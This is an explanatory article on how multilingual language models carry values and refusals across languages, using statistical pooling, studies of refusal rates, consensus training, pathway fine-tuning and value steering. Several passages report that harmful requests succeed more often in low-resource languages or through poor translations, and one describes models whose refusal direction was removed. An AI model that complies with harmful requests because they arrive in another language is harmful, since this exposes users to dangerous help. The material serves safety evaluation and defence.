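Models often answer less consistently in languages with little data. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), which compares English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, found much more uncertainty in how models began their answers in the low-resource languages. Yet if a model borrows nearly all its Yoruba values from other languages, those values should be steady, because the sampling noise, γ²D, is then close to zero.

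A researcher who asks about the uncle twice and gets different answers could be seeing several kinds of variation:

| Source of variation | How it appears | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of answers | The same model answers the same question differently the next time | Averaging repeated answers |
| Wording | A paraphrase or a new translation changes the answer | Averaging several wordings |
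| Model or training run | A retrained model, or another company's, answers differently | Averaging several training runs |
| Small test set | Another set of questions gives another score | More questions |

The formula γ²D describes how answers vary when a model is retrained, but people who use a finished model in Yoruba see only the variation caused by random sampling and prompt wording. A model can therefore pool strongly across languages and still seem erratic to its users.

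### Retraining the model

Pooling does seem to make training runs more alike. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, reanalysed an experiment in which three multilingual models learned to pick out names in text, using 61 datasets in 51 languages. One version of each model learned from a single dataset, and another learned from a mixture of all of them. The experimenters repeated the training with different random seeds, which change such things as the order of the examples. The table gives typical variation in F1, an accuracy score out of 100:

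| Model | Between training runs: one dataset | Between training runs: mixture | Between test sets: one dataset | Between test sets: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glot500 | 1.59 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| XLM-R | 1.24 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| mBERT | 1.15 | 0.81 | 1.36 | 1.47 |

Mixing the data cut the variation between runs by 30% to 62%. It hardly changed the variation between test sets, since extra training data adds no test questions. It raised the average scores of Glot500 and XLM-R by one or two points but lowered mBERT's by 3.6.

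Acquaye, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *MGhana-ST*, found the same trade-off with far less data. They trained models to translate speech from four Ghanaian languages into English, first separately and then jointly, with three random seeds each. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Joint training reduced the standard deviation between runs from 1.63 to 0.35 points for Ga and from 2.20 to 0.07 for Twi, and their average scores changed little. But scores fell by 7.0 points for Ewe and 5.1 for Fante. With only three runs per version, the reduction in deviation for Ga could be luck, though the one for Twi is too large for that. An earlier analysis by the same team, with one run per version, had found that joint training helped three of the four languages, but that result disappeared when they added seeds.

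Variation between runs can be larger than the effect a researcher is looking for. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model for Greek three times, changing only the seed. Two runs scored about 76% and one scored 68.7%, a gap larger than the effect of any change to the data or method. Reliably detecting the largest of those effects would take about 11 runs of each version.

These experiments support the prediction about values only indirectly, because they measured skills and varied the seed rather than the sample of text. But they suggest that the erratic answers in low-resource languages have some other cause.

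### How a steady rule gives unsteady answers

A model can borrow a value in full and still apply it unreliably if it represents the question badly. In the earlier example of harm scores, harmful requests in English averaged 3, and the model refused requests scoring above 1.5. Suppose the cut-off is now gradual, so that the chance of a refusal is σ(3 × (score − 1.5)), where σ is the same S-shaped function as before. This rule is the same in every language, but the score changes because another language retains only part of the English signal.

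Entropy measures how unpredictable the answers are. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) computes it over repeated answers as −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each answer. With two possible answers, it is 0 if the model always gives the same one and 0.69 if they are equally likely. For a typical harmful request, the invented rule gives:

| Retained share | Harm score | Chance of refusal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
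| 100% | 3.0 | 99% | 0.06 |
| 55% | 1.65 | 61% | 0.67 |
| 27% | 0.81 | 11% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3% | 0.12 |

At a retained share of 55%, the model has a nearly even chance of refusing, although its rule hasn't changed. Wording also matters more at that share. A paraphrase that lowers the score by 0.3 reduces the chance of refusal from 99% to 97% in English, but from 61% to 39% in the other language.

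The example also implies that answers should be least stable in languages where the model is partly competent. Where it has almost no competence, it may be consistently wrong. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes a small Llama model that was least accurate in Thai but answered more consistently in Thai than in English. The model greatly overused one of the three possible labels, which tends to make answers consistent.

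Other evidence links uncertainty to weak ability. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), the average entropy of one model's answers to a multilingual exam was 0.41 on questions it got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) found that models' answers to cultural questions agreed much less among lower-resource languages than among higher-resource ones. It warns that these languages also differ in script, region and translation quality.

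A bad translation can make a request look less harmful before it reaches the model. In the refusal test by Zhang and colleagues, the Bengali translation turned a question about selling drugs to children into one about selling them medicine. Even a firm rule against helping drug dealers applies much less clearly to the Bengali version.

### Borderline requests and single runs

Zhang and colleagues repeated each request ten times to separate requests that a model always handled the same way from borderline ones, which it sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. English had the smallest share of borderline requests and the lowest average entropy, while Javanese, Bengali and Swahili had high values of both. Yet Grok complied least often in Bengali, so a low failure rate doesn't imply stable behaviour.

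Uncertainty does not always mean a worse model, either. Models that were safer overall tended to have higher entropy, with a correlation of 0.59, partly because Grok's failures were more consistent. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) asked about contested events over several runs and found that DeepSeek's models were inconsistent in English as well as in Romanian and Hungarian.

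Testing each request only once can understate the risk from borderline requests, which a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. In an invented example, a model always complies with 5% of harmful requests in English and always refuses the rest. In Javanese, it complies with half of the requests 10% of the time and always refuses the others. The harmful-compliance rate is 5% in both languages, but someone who tries every request ten times would get harmful answers to 5% of them in English and about 33% in Javanese.

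With 315 requests, a single run in Javanese would find about 16 failures. A second run would also find about 16, but only one or two would be the same. A single run would therefore measure the overall rate fairly accurately, with a typical error of 1.2 percentage points, but its list of dangerous requests would be nearly useless. This is why repeating runs helped so much in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues. Even ten runs left room for improvement, since the underlying pattern explained over 85% of the variation after thirty.

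### Wording

Repeating the same prompt can't show how much the answer depends on the prompt's wording. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested repetition and rewording separately, using 12 models and ten questions about values from an international survey. They asked each question ten times in identical form, then with 30 versions of the opening instructions, which varied in tone and in how they described the respondent.

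When Nguyen and Ahmad ran the same test ten times on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its most deterministic settings, it gave the same answers every time. But when they varied the instructions for a question about whether homosexuality is justifiable, 25 of the 29 versions produced an answer different from the model's most common one. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

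Nguyen and Ahmad summarise the problem with a ratio:

(variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, meaning that noise was larger than the differences a researcher would want to interpret. This count slightly exaggerates the problem, because adding two standard deviations overstates their combined effect, and a question on which all the models agree will have a high ratio even if the answers are fairly stable.

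They didn't vary the language of the questions. But translating a question always rewords it too, so Amayuelas and colleagues compared the effect of substituting a synonym with the effect of changing the language.

### Forty-eight Swiss votes

Switzerland offers unusually good translations because its government sends voters a booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh before each federal referendum. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models the booklets' short summaries for 48 votes held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to answer yes or no. He set the randomness of the answers to zero and asked each question once per language. He left Gemini out of the main comparison because it refused to answer 98% of the German questions.

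| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
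| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh. It refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% comes from about 28 answers. Counting refusals as no votes would lower it to about 48%, still far above the German figure. The consistency score of 50% is probably too high, because when Mistral refuses to answer in one language, the score compares only the remaining languages.

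Scarcity of text doesn't explain the table as a whole. For six of the eight models, the share of yes votes in Romansh lies within the range of the other three languages. Llama's outlier is Italian, which has plenty of text.

The consistency scores also need to be compared with chance agreement. Grok nearly always votes no, so it would give the same answer in all four languages about 61% of the time even if its answers were unrelated across languages. For GPT-5.4 that figure is 13%, so chance explains much less of its 97.9% score. But GPT-5.4 may have memorized some results, since its German answers matched the actual outcome in 47 of 48 votes. A memorized result would produce the same answer in every language without reflecting any view of the proposal. Barmettler checked whether models matched the outcome less often for votes held after their release and found no significant drop, but he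 had only eight such votes each for Llama and Command A.

The study also allows a test of local values in two languages with plenty of data. French-speaking and German-speaking cantons often vote differently, particularly on Europe, welfare and the army. The models' French and German answers didn't diverge on the same proposals, which suggests that the models hadn't absorbed those differences. The correlation between the French-German gaps in the models' answers and those in the votes was −0.23, which isn't statistically significant.

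With 48 votes, the test had only a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Still, the rough 95% interval runs from −0.5 to just under 0.1, so any positive correlation is probably weak. This may be partly because most French text comes from outside Switzerland, so even a model with strong local values in French might vote like someone in France.

### Facts across languages and models

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, measured agreement on exam questions with known answers. They tested eight fairly small models in 20 languages. Two sets of answers can agree simply because both are mostly right, so the researchers corrected for accuracy:

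κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A model that answers 60% of four-option questions correctly in each of two languages would choose the same option in both on about 41% of questions if its errors were unrelated. If it actually chooses the same option on 70%, κ is about 0.49.

Larger models gave more consistent answers across languages, and consistency was higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects. Each model's answers in different languages were also more similar to each other than to other models' answers in the same language. In the political texts, however, language mattered much more than the choice of model. Models may share facts between languages more readily than ways of discussing politics, which would explain the difference, but the two studies used different models and measures.

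Different models' answers also agreed less in low-resource languages. The correlation between this agreement and the number of Wikipedia articles in a language was 0.92. Which chatbot someone uses therefore affects the answer more in Amharic than in English. Guessing may explain some of the disagreement, since models that lack the relevant information wouldn't necessarily make the same mistakes.

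### Judging values in fourteen languages

*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten leading models whether answers to contentious questions were appropriate, and compared their judgments with those of native speakers. This tests whether a model can recognise other people's standards, not which values its own answers express. Accuracy varied a good deal between languages, but each language had only 250 to 350 items. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the best and worst of 14 languages would differ by about 8.5 points by chance alone.

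A researcher can subtract this noise in the same way that small-area statisticians estimate A:

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Standard deviation between languages | After removing noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.7% (Chinese) | 83.1% (Spanish) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 59.4% (Korean) | 80.7% (Chinese) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 65.7% (English) | 75.1% (Spanish) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

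Kimi's accuracy varies across languages barely more than chance would produce. GPT-5.2's varies much more, but the pattern depends on the instructions. When Chen and colleagues replaced a short definition with a detailed checklist, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 79.1% in Chinese, now its best language, and fell to 68.3% in Spanish, now its second worst.

The checklist had made GPT-5.2 much stricter. Its accuracy on inappropriate answers rose from 58% to 95%, while its accuracy on appropriate ones fell from 92% to 37%. Each language had its own questions, so if the Spanish set contained more appropriate answers than the Chinese one, greater strictness would reverse the order of the two languages without any change in how well the model understood either.

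### Fifty prompts

An evaluator with a small budget has the same difficulty as a statistician with two respondents. If a model refuses a share p of n independent harmful prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a refusal rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 8 points with 50 prompts and about 2 points with 1,000. The formula works badly for small samples and extreme rates. If the model refuses all 50 prompts, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the true rate of harmful compliance could plausibly be nearly 6%.

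Repeating prompts is a poor substitute for writing new ones. If a model has a 90% chance of refusing each of 50 prompts, running each one ten times instead of once reduces the margin of error from 8 points to 2.6. But if it always refuses 45 of the prompts and never refuses the other five, repeats don't reduce the margin, because the uncertainty comes from which prompts were chosen for the test.

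Similar prompts also add less information than independent ones. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) grouped prompts by similarity of meaning and built a hierarchical model in which each group shares one success rate and counts once in the total. They found that standard methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the upper end, 50 prompts provide only as much information as about nine independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 20 points. In one test, a type of attack worked 31% of the time on one small model and 21% on another. After the correction, the figures were 26% and 24%.

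Adding more prompts can't correct a judge model's errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an evaluation in which judge models agreed with people less often in Bengali and Odia than in other languages. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests in both English and Bengali, and the judge mislabels 5% of the English answers and 15% of the Bengali ones. The measured refusal rates would be 86% and 78%, an eight-point gap caused by the judge's errors.

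### Pooling the test results

An evaluator can apply partial pooling to the results themselves. Suppose refusal rates average 90% across many languages, with a true standard deviation of 5 points between them. In squared percentage points, A is 25. With 50 independent prompts at a 90% refusal rate, D is 18, so

γ = 25 / (25 + 18) = 0.58.

For a typical language, this reduces the margin of error from 8.3 points to 6.3, the same gain as adding 36 prompts. It also prevents false alarms. If 20 languages all had a true refusal rate of 90%, the worst of them would score about 82% on 50 prompts by chance, and someone would probably report that as a real difference.

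Now suppose one language scores 70%. Its pooled estimate is

0.58 × 70 + 0.42 × 90 ≈ 78%.

If the developer requires a refusal rate of at least 75%, the language fails on its own data but passes after pooling. The borrowing can be even stronger, because the value of 18 for D is based on a true rate near 90%. At 70%, the sampling variance is 42, which gives a γ of 0.37 and a pooled estimate of about 82.5%.

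The 70% result should itself make the evaluator doubt the model. It is 20 points below the average, and the expected standard deviation of a direct estimate is √(25 + 18), or 6.6 points. Only about one language in 400 should be that far from the average. The most likely explanations are that this language doesn't belong with the others or that something went wrong in the test, such as a bad translation.

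Better statistical models hide less of a real gap. The horseshoe prior that Zhang and colleagues used for individual requests would leave a large gap mostly intact if the data supported it well, though 50 prompts may be too few. A regression on script and resource class, like the one Uppadhyay and colleagues fitted to ability scores, could give a more suitable value to shrink the estimate toward. If similar languages average 80%, the same weight produces an estimate of 74%, and the language fails.

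### What to report with a pooled estimate

The direct estimate should always appear next to the pooled one, with enough detail for a reader to see how much was borrowed. For the language in the example, that would be:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 70% (35 of 50 prompts), 95% interval 56% to 81% |
| Target | 90%, the average across languages |
| Standard deviation between languages | 5 points |
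| Pooling weight | 0.58 |
| Pooled estimate | 78%, 95% interval 72% to 85% |
| Distance from the target | 3 standard deviations |

The pooled interval is narrower than the direct one and excludes the 70% that the evaluator observed. A reader who saw only the pooled row would reasonably conclude that the language was safer than its own data suggest.

The evaluator should also report how many prompts are really distinct, how many times each one was run, and how the result changed under a second translation. Native speakers should check a sample of the judge's decisions in that language. The evaluator should count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent replies separately, since Mistral's Romansh votes look quite different once the refusals are shown.

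An average over many languages needs its own margin of error, which is a poor guide to the error in any one language's score. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) weights every language equally in its averages, however few test items a language has, and reports a standard error of at most half a point for those averages. The score for a single language with 50 prompts can easily be off by eight points.

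The useful next step for the language at 70% is to write more prompts. If the rate is still 70% after 1,000 prompts, the pooled estimate will be about 71%, and the developer will no longer be able to attribute the result to the small sample size.

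## Changing how much a language borrows

Developers have little Yoruba data to train with, so they often change a model's behaviour in Yoruba by accident, while training it on something in English. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) measured how far such a change can spread. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then trained one copy on 5,000 English examples of helpful answers and another on 5,000 English coding exercises. A judge model scored all the versions on questions where an animal's welfare was at stake, such as how a farmer should deal with wild horses on his land.

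| Model | 30 English questions | 84 questions in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| After helpfulness training | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| After coding training | 65.2% | 48.6% |

All the fine-tuning data was in English, yet helpfulness training cut the score by about 41% in both columns. The drop in percentage points was larger in English (24.5 against 15.7), so the transfer looks complete in relative terms but only partial in absolute terms.

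The kind of training mattered a great deal. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpful conversation relies on the same internal representations as moral judgement, while coding mostly relies on others. They did not examine the model's activations, and the helpfulness training may simply have made the model worse at answering. The training examples came from a dataset with known quality problems, and the model's score on the test's control questions also fell, from 56% to 22%. Reinforcement learning with different helpfulness prompts produced the same ordering in English (15.4% for helpfulness, 30.3% for coding), but the two runs used different reward models.

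Seawell and colleagues also argue that compassion carries over between languages while general moral reasoning does not, but their broader test of moral reasoning can't support this contrast because its English result did not repeat. The coding-trained model first led by 25.5 points in English, and the lead disappeared in a larger run that added Malay and Hindi questions. That run included the same 67 English questions, and the lead on those was only 2.8 points.

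After helpfulness training, the model replied in Hindi to only 23% of the Hindi questions. If it also answered many of the foreign-language animal questions in English, part of the apparent transfer is just the model's English behaviour.

### Refusals learned from English alone

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested deliberate transfer. They started with two Llama models that complied with most harmful requests because other developers had removed the refusal direction. They then trained the models to prefer refusals to harmful replies, using about 2,900 pairs of answers for each of 12 European languages. The table gives the average harmful-compliance rate in the six languages with less data (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian), all of which have far more text than Yoruba.

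| Refusal training | 8-billion model | 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough, and the larger model's results support this. After English-only training, that model complied with 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. The researchers also write that the balanced 12-language set gave the lowest compliance rates at both model sizes. For the small model, however, it gave the highest rate of the four training sets, although it had twelve times as many examples as the English set.

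The small model's good result probably comes partly from answering in the wrong language. English-only training reduced its share of replies in the user's language by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the larger model kept to the right language almost every time. An English refusal counts as a success in a harmful-compliance rate, but a Slovak speaker who asks about suicide and receives a stock English sentence gets little help. The safest ready-made model in the study, gpt-oss-20b, nearly always refused this way.

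These models had also learned to refuse before. Retraining may have restored that behaviour, in which case a model that had never learned to refuse would need more than 2,900 English examples.

### Five places to intervene

Suppose Yoruba speakers average 8 on whether the nephew should keep supporting his uncle, the shared value is 4, and γ is 0.2. (The numbers are again invented.) Four kinds of intervention would change the model's value as follows:

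| Intervention | What it changes | Model's value in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8 |
| More Yoruba data | γ rises, say to 0.5 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.0 |
| Different source languages | The target moves, say to 7 | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.2 |
| Consensus training | γ falls to 0, and the target becomes the most common answer, say 5 | 5.0 |
| Steering | Every language moves by the same amount, say 2 | 4.8 + 2 = 6.8 |

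A fifth intervention, training that targets shared safety pathways, doesn't fit in the table because the formula assumes that a shared norm reaches each language in full, and this training changes how much of it does.

### More local data

Developers can raise γ by collecting native text, but much of what they collect isn't native. In *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined Luxembourgish, which has about 400,000 speakers. It should be an easy case because it is close to German, has borrowed heavily from French and has state support. They ran a language detector over four collections of English sentences paired with translations labelled as Luxembourgish. In one collection, 99.4% of the translations were in another language, compared with 70%, 21% and 0.8% in the other three. A developer who trusted the labels would believe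 that γ was rising while adding text in other languages.

Lemofouet and colleagues describe several projects that made safety data for particular places. CultureGuard produced 386,000 examples in nine languages, adapted them to local culture and had native speakers check them. A guard model (a separate model that screens requests and answers) trained on these examples did better on non-English tests than guards trained on translated English. Adding naively translated data made LionGuard 2, a guard for Singapore, worse. For Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. So n in the formula should count usable evidence, which may be a small fraction of the tokens.

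Even good native data seems to work best when combined with text in larger languages. Philippy and colleagues report that a model did better in Luxembourgish after being given worked examples that paired English, French or German instructions with Luxembourgish answers than after being given examples entirely in Luxembourgish. This is welcome for skills, but where values are involved, instructions written from a German or American point of view may also pass on German or American assumptions.

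Fine-tuning on local data can also weaken refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues cite experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning a safe model on only harmless text in a new language made it less safe. A developer who adds Yoruba text to get more local advice about uncles should rerun the refusal tests.

Oversampling, which means showing the model the same text more often, is easier than collecting more text. In the survey example, it would be like counting each respondent's answer several times. This gives local answers more weight, as a larger sample would, but doesn't reduce the sampling noise.

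| Local data | Weight on local answers | Average squared error | Squared error, district at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two respondents | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.92 |
| Two respondents, each counted five times | 0.56 | 1.43 | 3.01 |
| Ten respondents | 0.56 | 0.44 | 2.02 |

Counting each answer five times nearly halves the error for the unusual district but nearly doubles the average error. That could be a good trade-off for a developer who worries most about the worst-served communities. Repetition also magnifies any bias in the text. Repeating the Bemba web corpus, which is almost entirely biblical, would bring the model's values closer to scripture and possibly further from those of Bemba speakers.

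### Different lenders

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the small model in one language at a time, which shows how good each language is as a source of refusals. Some of the resulting harmful-compliance rates were:

| Training language | Tested in English | Tested in Polish | Tested in Lithuanian | Tested in Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| French | 1.1% | 2.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
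| Polish | 12.0% | 3.4% | 14.7% | 19.6% |
| Lithuanian | 26.6% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 33.0% | 18.0% | 8.1% |

English training protected Latvian better than Latvian training did. It also protected six of the other ten non-English languages better than training in those languages did. Lithuanian and Latvian are each other's closest living relatives, yet each was a poor source for the other. In these figures, the amount of data behind the source language seems to matter more than how closely the languages are related, although Krasnodębska and colleagues say that safety transfers better between related languages. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, however, English was the worst source for Swahili, so the best source probably depends on what the model already learned from each language.

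For refusals, the norm is the same in every source language, so the choice of source affects only how well the norm transfers. In the uncle example, the choice also determines which norm transfers. On family obligations, Igbo or Hausa speakers may well be closer to Yoruba speakers than Americans are, so a developer might want the model to borrow from Igbo or Hausa. But neither language has much text, and if norms transfer from them as poorly as from Latvian, the more suitable norm would barely reach Yoruba. A developer may have to choose between a source language with suitable values and one whose values transfer well.

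### Consensus training

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* addresses models that give the same user different cultural answers in different languages. For example, a model whose instructions state that the user is British may name Shakespeare as the great national writer when she asks in English, but Cervantes when she asks in Spanish. The paper proposes C-3PO, a method that has the model answer multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages (English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian). The option the model chooses in the most languages becomes the preferred answer, provided it is chosen in at least two languages and there is no tie. Training then makes that answer more likely in all eight.

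This is close to complete pooling, with one vote per language. An unusual language can shift an average a little, but it has no effect on a vote it loses. Constrained estimators do the opposite by restoring differences that pooling has removed. The eight votes also aren't independent, because they all come from one model that learned mostly from a few large languages.

C-3PO made answers more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, consistency rose from 0.31 to 0.41 for a small Qwen model, from 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma 2 27B. Consistency also improved when the models answered without options to choose from.

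Performance dropped mainly in Llama. When told a user's nationality, it gave an answer that fitted the country 43.1% of the time, down from 49.9%. Its score on questions about the eight countries in the training data fell from 69.8% to 62.0%. A milder version of the consensus rule recovered most of both losses. American answers were somewhat more common among the training targets than in the original answers, but in the finished models no country's share of answers changed by more than 1.2 points.

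A simpler way to pool completely is to translate each request into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Krasnodębska and colleagues tried this with tasks such as rephrasing a text or giving an opinion. In lower-resource languages, the small models' answers were more fluent and correct than when they answered directly, while the 70-billion-parameter model gained little. A Yoruba speaker using such a system would get answers in better Yoruba, but the values in those answers would be entirely English.

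### A better route to a shared norm

A model that has a norm but fails to apply it in Bengali doesn't need a new target or a larger γ. Miao and colleagues tried to repair the connection between the norm and the language. They looked for neurons that contribute to refusing harmful requests but not to ordinary answers. Then they linked neurons in neighbouring layers into pathways if the two were active together on harmful requests or if changing one altered the other. Finally, they trained only the parameters on the English pathways, using harmful English requests paired with refusals, and translations of both.

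For Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful-compliance rates on two collections of requests were:

| Training | Bengali, AdvBench-x | Swahili, AdvBench-x | Bengali, MultiJail | Swahili, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 48.6% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.2% | 17.3% | 31.8% | 39.4% |
| Pathway training | 2.1% | 1.4% | 10.8% | 5.7% |

The method changes less than 1% of the parameters, and scores on school maths and general knowledge barely moved. But when Miao and colleagues trained an equal number of randomly chosen pathways in Llama as a control, the average rate on MultiJail still fell from 31.9% to 9.0%, compared with 5.0% for the selected pathways. Most of the improvement in that model therefore came from the training data rather than the choice of pathways. The choice mattered far more in Qwen3-8B, where the rate fell only to 26.9% with random pathways, compared with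 8.3% with the selected ones.

The most useful result for sparse languages is that training can lower a language's rate on MultiJail without using any data in that language. Miao and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B in Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali, each time after training it without data in the language being tested. The average rate fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Bengali's rate fell from 13.0% to 7.3%, which was still the highest of the five. In the account of partial transfer suggested for Grok, this would be an increase in t, the share of the English change that reaches the other language.

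A test also has to include harmless requests in the same languages, to show that the route has improved and that the model isn't just refusing more requests of every kind.

### Steering toward a named value system

The interventions so far take their target from the model's training data or its own answers. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an outside target of twelve "Chinese Social Values", including prosperity, harmony, the rule of law, patriotism and friendliness. The twelve values match the core socialist values that the Chinese Communist Party has promoted since 2012.

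The researchers built dilemmas from topics in *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. Each dilemma offers one action that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it, usually for personal or short-term gain. Human reviewers filtered the Chinese set and checked its translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. For each value, the researchers averaged the model's activations for the actions that uphold it and subtracted the average for the actions that sacrifice it, much as others compute a refusal direction. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations as it answered, at the layers where the two kinds of action differ most, without changing its parameters.

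Steering raised the models' agreement with the upholding actions, scored out of 100, by 5.9 points on average. Most models already agreed strongly, so their scores often had little room to rise. Mistral 7B gained the most in Chinese, rising from 63.6 to 83.4, while Qwen2.5-32B gained only about one point on average. Arrows computed from Chinese dilemmas also worked in the other five languages. Qwen3-8B's scores on general-knowledge tests fell by at most half a point, with the largest drop in the humanities. Applying the arrow at every layer lowered agreement by 5 points and made the text much more repetitive.

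Adding the same arrow in every language resembles the simplest form of benchmarking, in which a statistician shifts every district's estimate by the same amount. If the model's answers were two points less patriotic in Arabic than in Chinese, they would probably still be less patriotic in Arabic afterwards, unless both reached the top of the scale. All six languages have plenty of text, but an arrow from Chinese might do very little in languages such as Bashkir, where the refusal direction is nearly at right angles to the English one.

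A Yoruba community association could use the same technique, and so could a government that wants the model to express official values in every language spoken in its territory. Nothing in the results suggests that the technique works only for values the speakers hold.

### What should be the same everywhere

For some norms, nearly everybody wants complete pooling. A model that refuses to help build a chemical weapon in English should refuse in Yoruba too. Krasnodębska and colleagues' refusal set mostly covers requests of this kind, but its 14 categories also include defamation and elections, on which the law differs even within Europe. They cite earlier work that labelled harms in eight languages as global or local. In the pooling formula, A is zero for some refusals and not for others.

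Medicine is a harder case. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers disagree about it. Most people who build multilingual medical tests favour consistency, at least implicitly. They translate the questions and keep the original answer as the correct one in every language. Their best argument is safety, since a patient who gets a worse answer in Hindi than in English may be harmed. They could cite a study that found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 made more stigmatising judgements about mental illness in Chinese than in English and underestimated the severity of depression. Those results would be hard to justify as respect for Chinese culture.

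Researchers who study culture in language models tend to favour adaptation, arguing that supposedly universal answers often come from one country. In an evaluation of a sexual-health chatbot for Indian women, advice about diet lost points under a standard scoring guide because it didn't match a list of fish sold in America, and advice about breastfeeding lost points because it left out US federal law. Guidelines also differ between rich countries. American doctors estimate the risk of fractures from osteoporosis with a tool that uses about ten variables, while doctors in German-speaking countries use one with more than fifty.

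Much of this dispute would disappear if both sides separated principles from circumstances. The same rule, "Follow the guideline that applies where the patient lives", leads to different answers in Boston and Berlin. The applicable guideline depends on the patient's country, not the language of the question, because a question in Spanish may come from Madrid, Oaxaca or Buenos Aires. The two sides would still disagree about values, such as whether a doctor should tell the patient or the family first, and how much weight to give traditional remedies. Bui and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of Africans rely on herbal medicine for primary care. This is a good reason for a model's answers to cover herbal medicine and include a question about what the patient is taking, but it isn't evidence that the remedies work.

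Professionals are divided too. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States who worked in medicine, language technology or anthropology. Respondents chose between two positions: that the language of a medical question should not affect the answer, or that the answer should reflect the medical approaches of the culture in which people speak the language. Among medical professionals, the shares favouring adaptation were:

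| Country | Respondents | Favoured adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 53 | 57% |
| Spain | 57 | 47% |
| Germany | 60 | 35% |

Only the difference between the United States and Germany is statistically significant. The American figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is compatible with an even split. Only Germany has a clear majority either way. The language technologists were also divided, while at least 75% of the anthropologists in each country favoured adaptation. The choice was crude, since a doctor who wanted answers to vary by country but not by language could agree with neither position. The survey also did not include any country where most patients speak a low-resource language.

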